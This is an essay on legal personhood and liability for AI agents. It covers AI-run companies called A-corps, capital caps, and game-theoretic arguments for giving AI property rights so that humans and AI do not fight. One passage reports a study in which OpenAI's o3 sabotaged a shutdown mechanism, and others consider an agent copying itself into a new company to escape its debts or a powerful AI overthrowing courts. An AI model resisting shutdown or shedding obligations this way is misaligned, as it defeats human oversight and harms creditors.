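Software is worse security than a ship. A buyer will pay for a ship because there is only one of it, but an agent built on open-source code may sell for almost nothing because anyone can copy the code for free. Arresting the software could deter the agent by stopping its work, but the claimant would depend on the agent's operating capital for compensation. If the agent keeps $30,000 to pay for its servers, personhood raises W from zero to $30,000, which would cover 6% of a $500,000 claim.

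Salib and Goldstein go further and propose that AI systems should be able to keep what they earn. Their proposal covers artificial general intelligence, meaning systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, and they expect these systems to have goals that humans don't share. They want the systems to have the right to make contracts, own property and sue for wrongs done to them. The rights support one another. A contract is worth little to an AI system if its owner can take the proceeds, as present law allows. And if people could destroy AI systems with impunity, any offer they made to one would look more like a threat.

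Their main purpose is to prevent violence between humans and AI. In their model, each side gets 3,000 if neither attacks and 1,000 if both do. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. Both sides therefore attack and end up worse off, like the buyer and seller who had no contract. A treaty against attacking would not be credible, because if one side broke it and won, there would be no court to hear the case and perhaps nobody left to bring it.

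But courts can enforce small trades, such as computing power in return for a vaccine. If each trade is worth 3 to each side, after 1,667 trades each side has gained 5,001, more than a successful attack would have brought. Both sides would then prefer to keep trading.

Salib and Goldstein ignore discounting in this calculation and say including it would generally just mean more trades were needed. That is true only if the discount is small. If each trade is worth 1% less than the one before, an endless series is worth only 300 in total, and attacking remains the better choice. Trading is the better choice only if the discount is below 0.06% per trade. Two sides could easily meet that condition if they traded many times a day, but probably not if they traded once a month.

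The treaty example shows a limit on promises that does not depend on wealth. Even an AI system with a trillion dollars could not make a legally credible promise not to overthrow the courts, because the promise could be enforced only if the courts survived the breach.

If an AI system owned property, courts could take some of it when the system broke an ordinary promise. Salib and Goldstein suggest fines, as well as bans from certain kinds of business, like the disbarment of a dishonest lawyer. If an AI system broke a rule meant to stop it from becoming too powerful, they would base the penalty on how far the breach had helped it towards that power, so the penalty could be much larger than the harm done so far. A fine still can't take more than the AI system owns, as Shavell found for people, but a ban can cost it more than that because it also takes away future income.

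If the law denied AI systems a discharge from their debts, as Salib suggested to Filan it could, their future income could raise the cap above the human level. An AI system that owned nothing but could spare $100,000 a year would then pay the supplier's whole $500,000 claim over five years, ignoring interest. But it would keep nothing from those five years of work, and it might be able to escape the debt by continuing under another identity, which a human can't do.

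### Companies that software already controls

Some of the effects of legal personhood may not require lawmakers to create a new kind of person. The legal scholar Shawn Bayern has argued that private agreements can let autonomous software control a legal entity, including a company that no longer has any members. Such a company would owe its own debts and could build up its own assets. But it would have no owner who could add money in a bad year, and a supplier who asked a court to pierce the veil would have no owner to hold liable.

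Lynn LoPucki, another legal scholar, argued for a ban on businesses run by algorithms because he thought they would be useful mostly for crime. Arbel and colleagues reply that A-corps would help prevent crime, since each would have a named human owner and a signed record of what it did. LoPucki also worried that such companies would move to whichever country regulated them least. Arbel and colleagues propose requiring credentials from any AI agent before it can sell to Americans or buy computing power, so that an A-corp would gain little by registering somewhere lax.

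They concede that the law would have to require this, because many businesses would rather not ask whom they are dealing with. They propose penalising businesses that fail to check, possibly by making them jointly liable for the harm. The credential would identify the A-corp but normally not its human owner, whose name investigators could obtain later. A supplier would then know which A-corp owed it money, but not whether the person behind it had a good reputation to lose.

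Present law stops well short of an A-corp. Salib and Goldstein state that, by default, AI systems cannot make enforceable contracts. Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, requires a corporation's directors to be natural persons. Wyoming and Tennessee come closer, because they recognise DAOs that an algorithm governs, and Wyoming may treat a DAO that meets its requirements as a limited liability company. Members of such a DAO would have the limited liability that Ooki's members lacked. In February 2017 the European Parliament went further and suggested making a class of "electronic persons" liable for harm, but only in a resolution that made recommendations to the European Commission.

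Other proposals would leave AI systems without personhood and have them deal through a human intermediary who can sue. A trustee could hold $50,000 for an AI system, sign its contracts, and go to court if a counterparty failed to pay. The counterparty would want to know whether the trustee was promising his own money or only the fund. The AI system would have a worse problem, because it could not sue a trustee who kept the $50,000.

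### Walking away from a debt

An AI agent whose A-corp owes more than it owns might abandon it and continue operating through a new one. The new A-corp could use the same model and instructions and a copy of the memory, but it would owe the old creditors nothing.

Arbel and colleagues' best reply is that an agent can copy itself but not its money. They compare a stored copy of a model to DNA in a test tube, since the copy does nothing until someone provides the means to run it. A copy that left its A-corp would need to buy computing power, and sellers would rather deal with a registered company they could sue. So an agent that leaves has to start again without the assets it left behind.

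That is a strong deterrent for the A-corp with $5 million. If it owes $500,000, an agent that abandoned it would give up $4.5 million to avoid a debt the A-corp could easily pay. If the A-corp with $50,000 owes the same amount, its agent would lose only that $50,000, which is the cap, and escape the other $450,000. The $300,000 gain from cancelling the supplier's order would still be worth having unless a lost reputation and the cost of setting up again came to more than $260,000.

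The A-corp's chief advantage also makes it harder for a debt to follow an agent into a new A-corp. A court never has to decide which AI system acted, because in law only the A-corp did. But that also means the debt belongs to that A-corp alone. A court that wanted the debt to follow the agent would have to decide whether the program in the new A-corp was the same one, which is the question Arbel and colleagues designed the A-corp to avoid.

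They do expect AI managers to become attached to their A-corps, because A-corps with attached managers would tend to do better than the rest. Palisade Research found that OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial experiments. When the instructions warned that the computer held the only copy of the model, resistance increased among the models that already resisted shutdown. A model with copies elsewhere may therefore have less reason to resist the end of any one A-corp. This limited evidence doesn't show how an AI manager would treat a debt, but it gives creditors no reason to rely on attachment.

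Creditors would do better to rely on the human owner, whom the agent can't copy. A registry that lists owners could refuse a new A-corp to anyone whose last A-corp left a judgment unpaid. A court could also make the new A-corp pay that judgment if it had taken over the old one's customers and contracts. But an owner could pay a friend to register the new A-corp, and the creditor would have to prove the connection.

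### Keeping the cap from falling

Lawmakers could require each A-corp to hold minimum capital. A minimum of $350,000 would make the promise to the supplier credible, and $500,000 would cover the supplier's whole loss. Either figure would be far too high for an agent that books restaurant tables and too low for one that orders ships.

The registry offers a more precise method. It could cap the total of an A-corp's open promises at the amount of money behind them, much as a provider of verifiable agent insurance could limit its open sessions to what its reserve covers. The money would also have to stay in the A-corp until the promises were performed. Otherwise, the owner could pay it to herself as a dividend after the supplier had checked that it was there.

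Compulsory insurance would help with an agent's mistakes, but the policy would generally not pay if the A-corp cancelled a contract on purpose. Personhood might even narrow the cover. If an owner deploys an agent directly and it breaks a contract she wanted to keep, she can say she did not intend the breach. In an A-corp, the AI manager's act is the company's own, so an insurer could argue that the policyholder broke the contract deliberately.

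If the owner were liable without limit, the supplier could reach her $2 million as well as the A-corp's $50,000, and the expected loss from breach would return to $420,000. Under a version of the double liability that bank shareholders once had, she would owe up to another $50,000 on a $50,000 investment, and the expected loss would be only $100,000. Partial liability would make the promise credible only if she owed up to six times her investment.

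A narrower rule could make her return any dividends from, say, the previous three years if the A-corp failed to pay its debts. After the $4.9 million dividend, the supplier could then collect from the whole $5 million, as long as she had not spent the money. The rule would not help a supplier that dealt with an A-corp in its first month, when the A-corp had $50,000 and had never paid a dividend.
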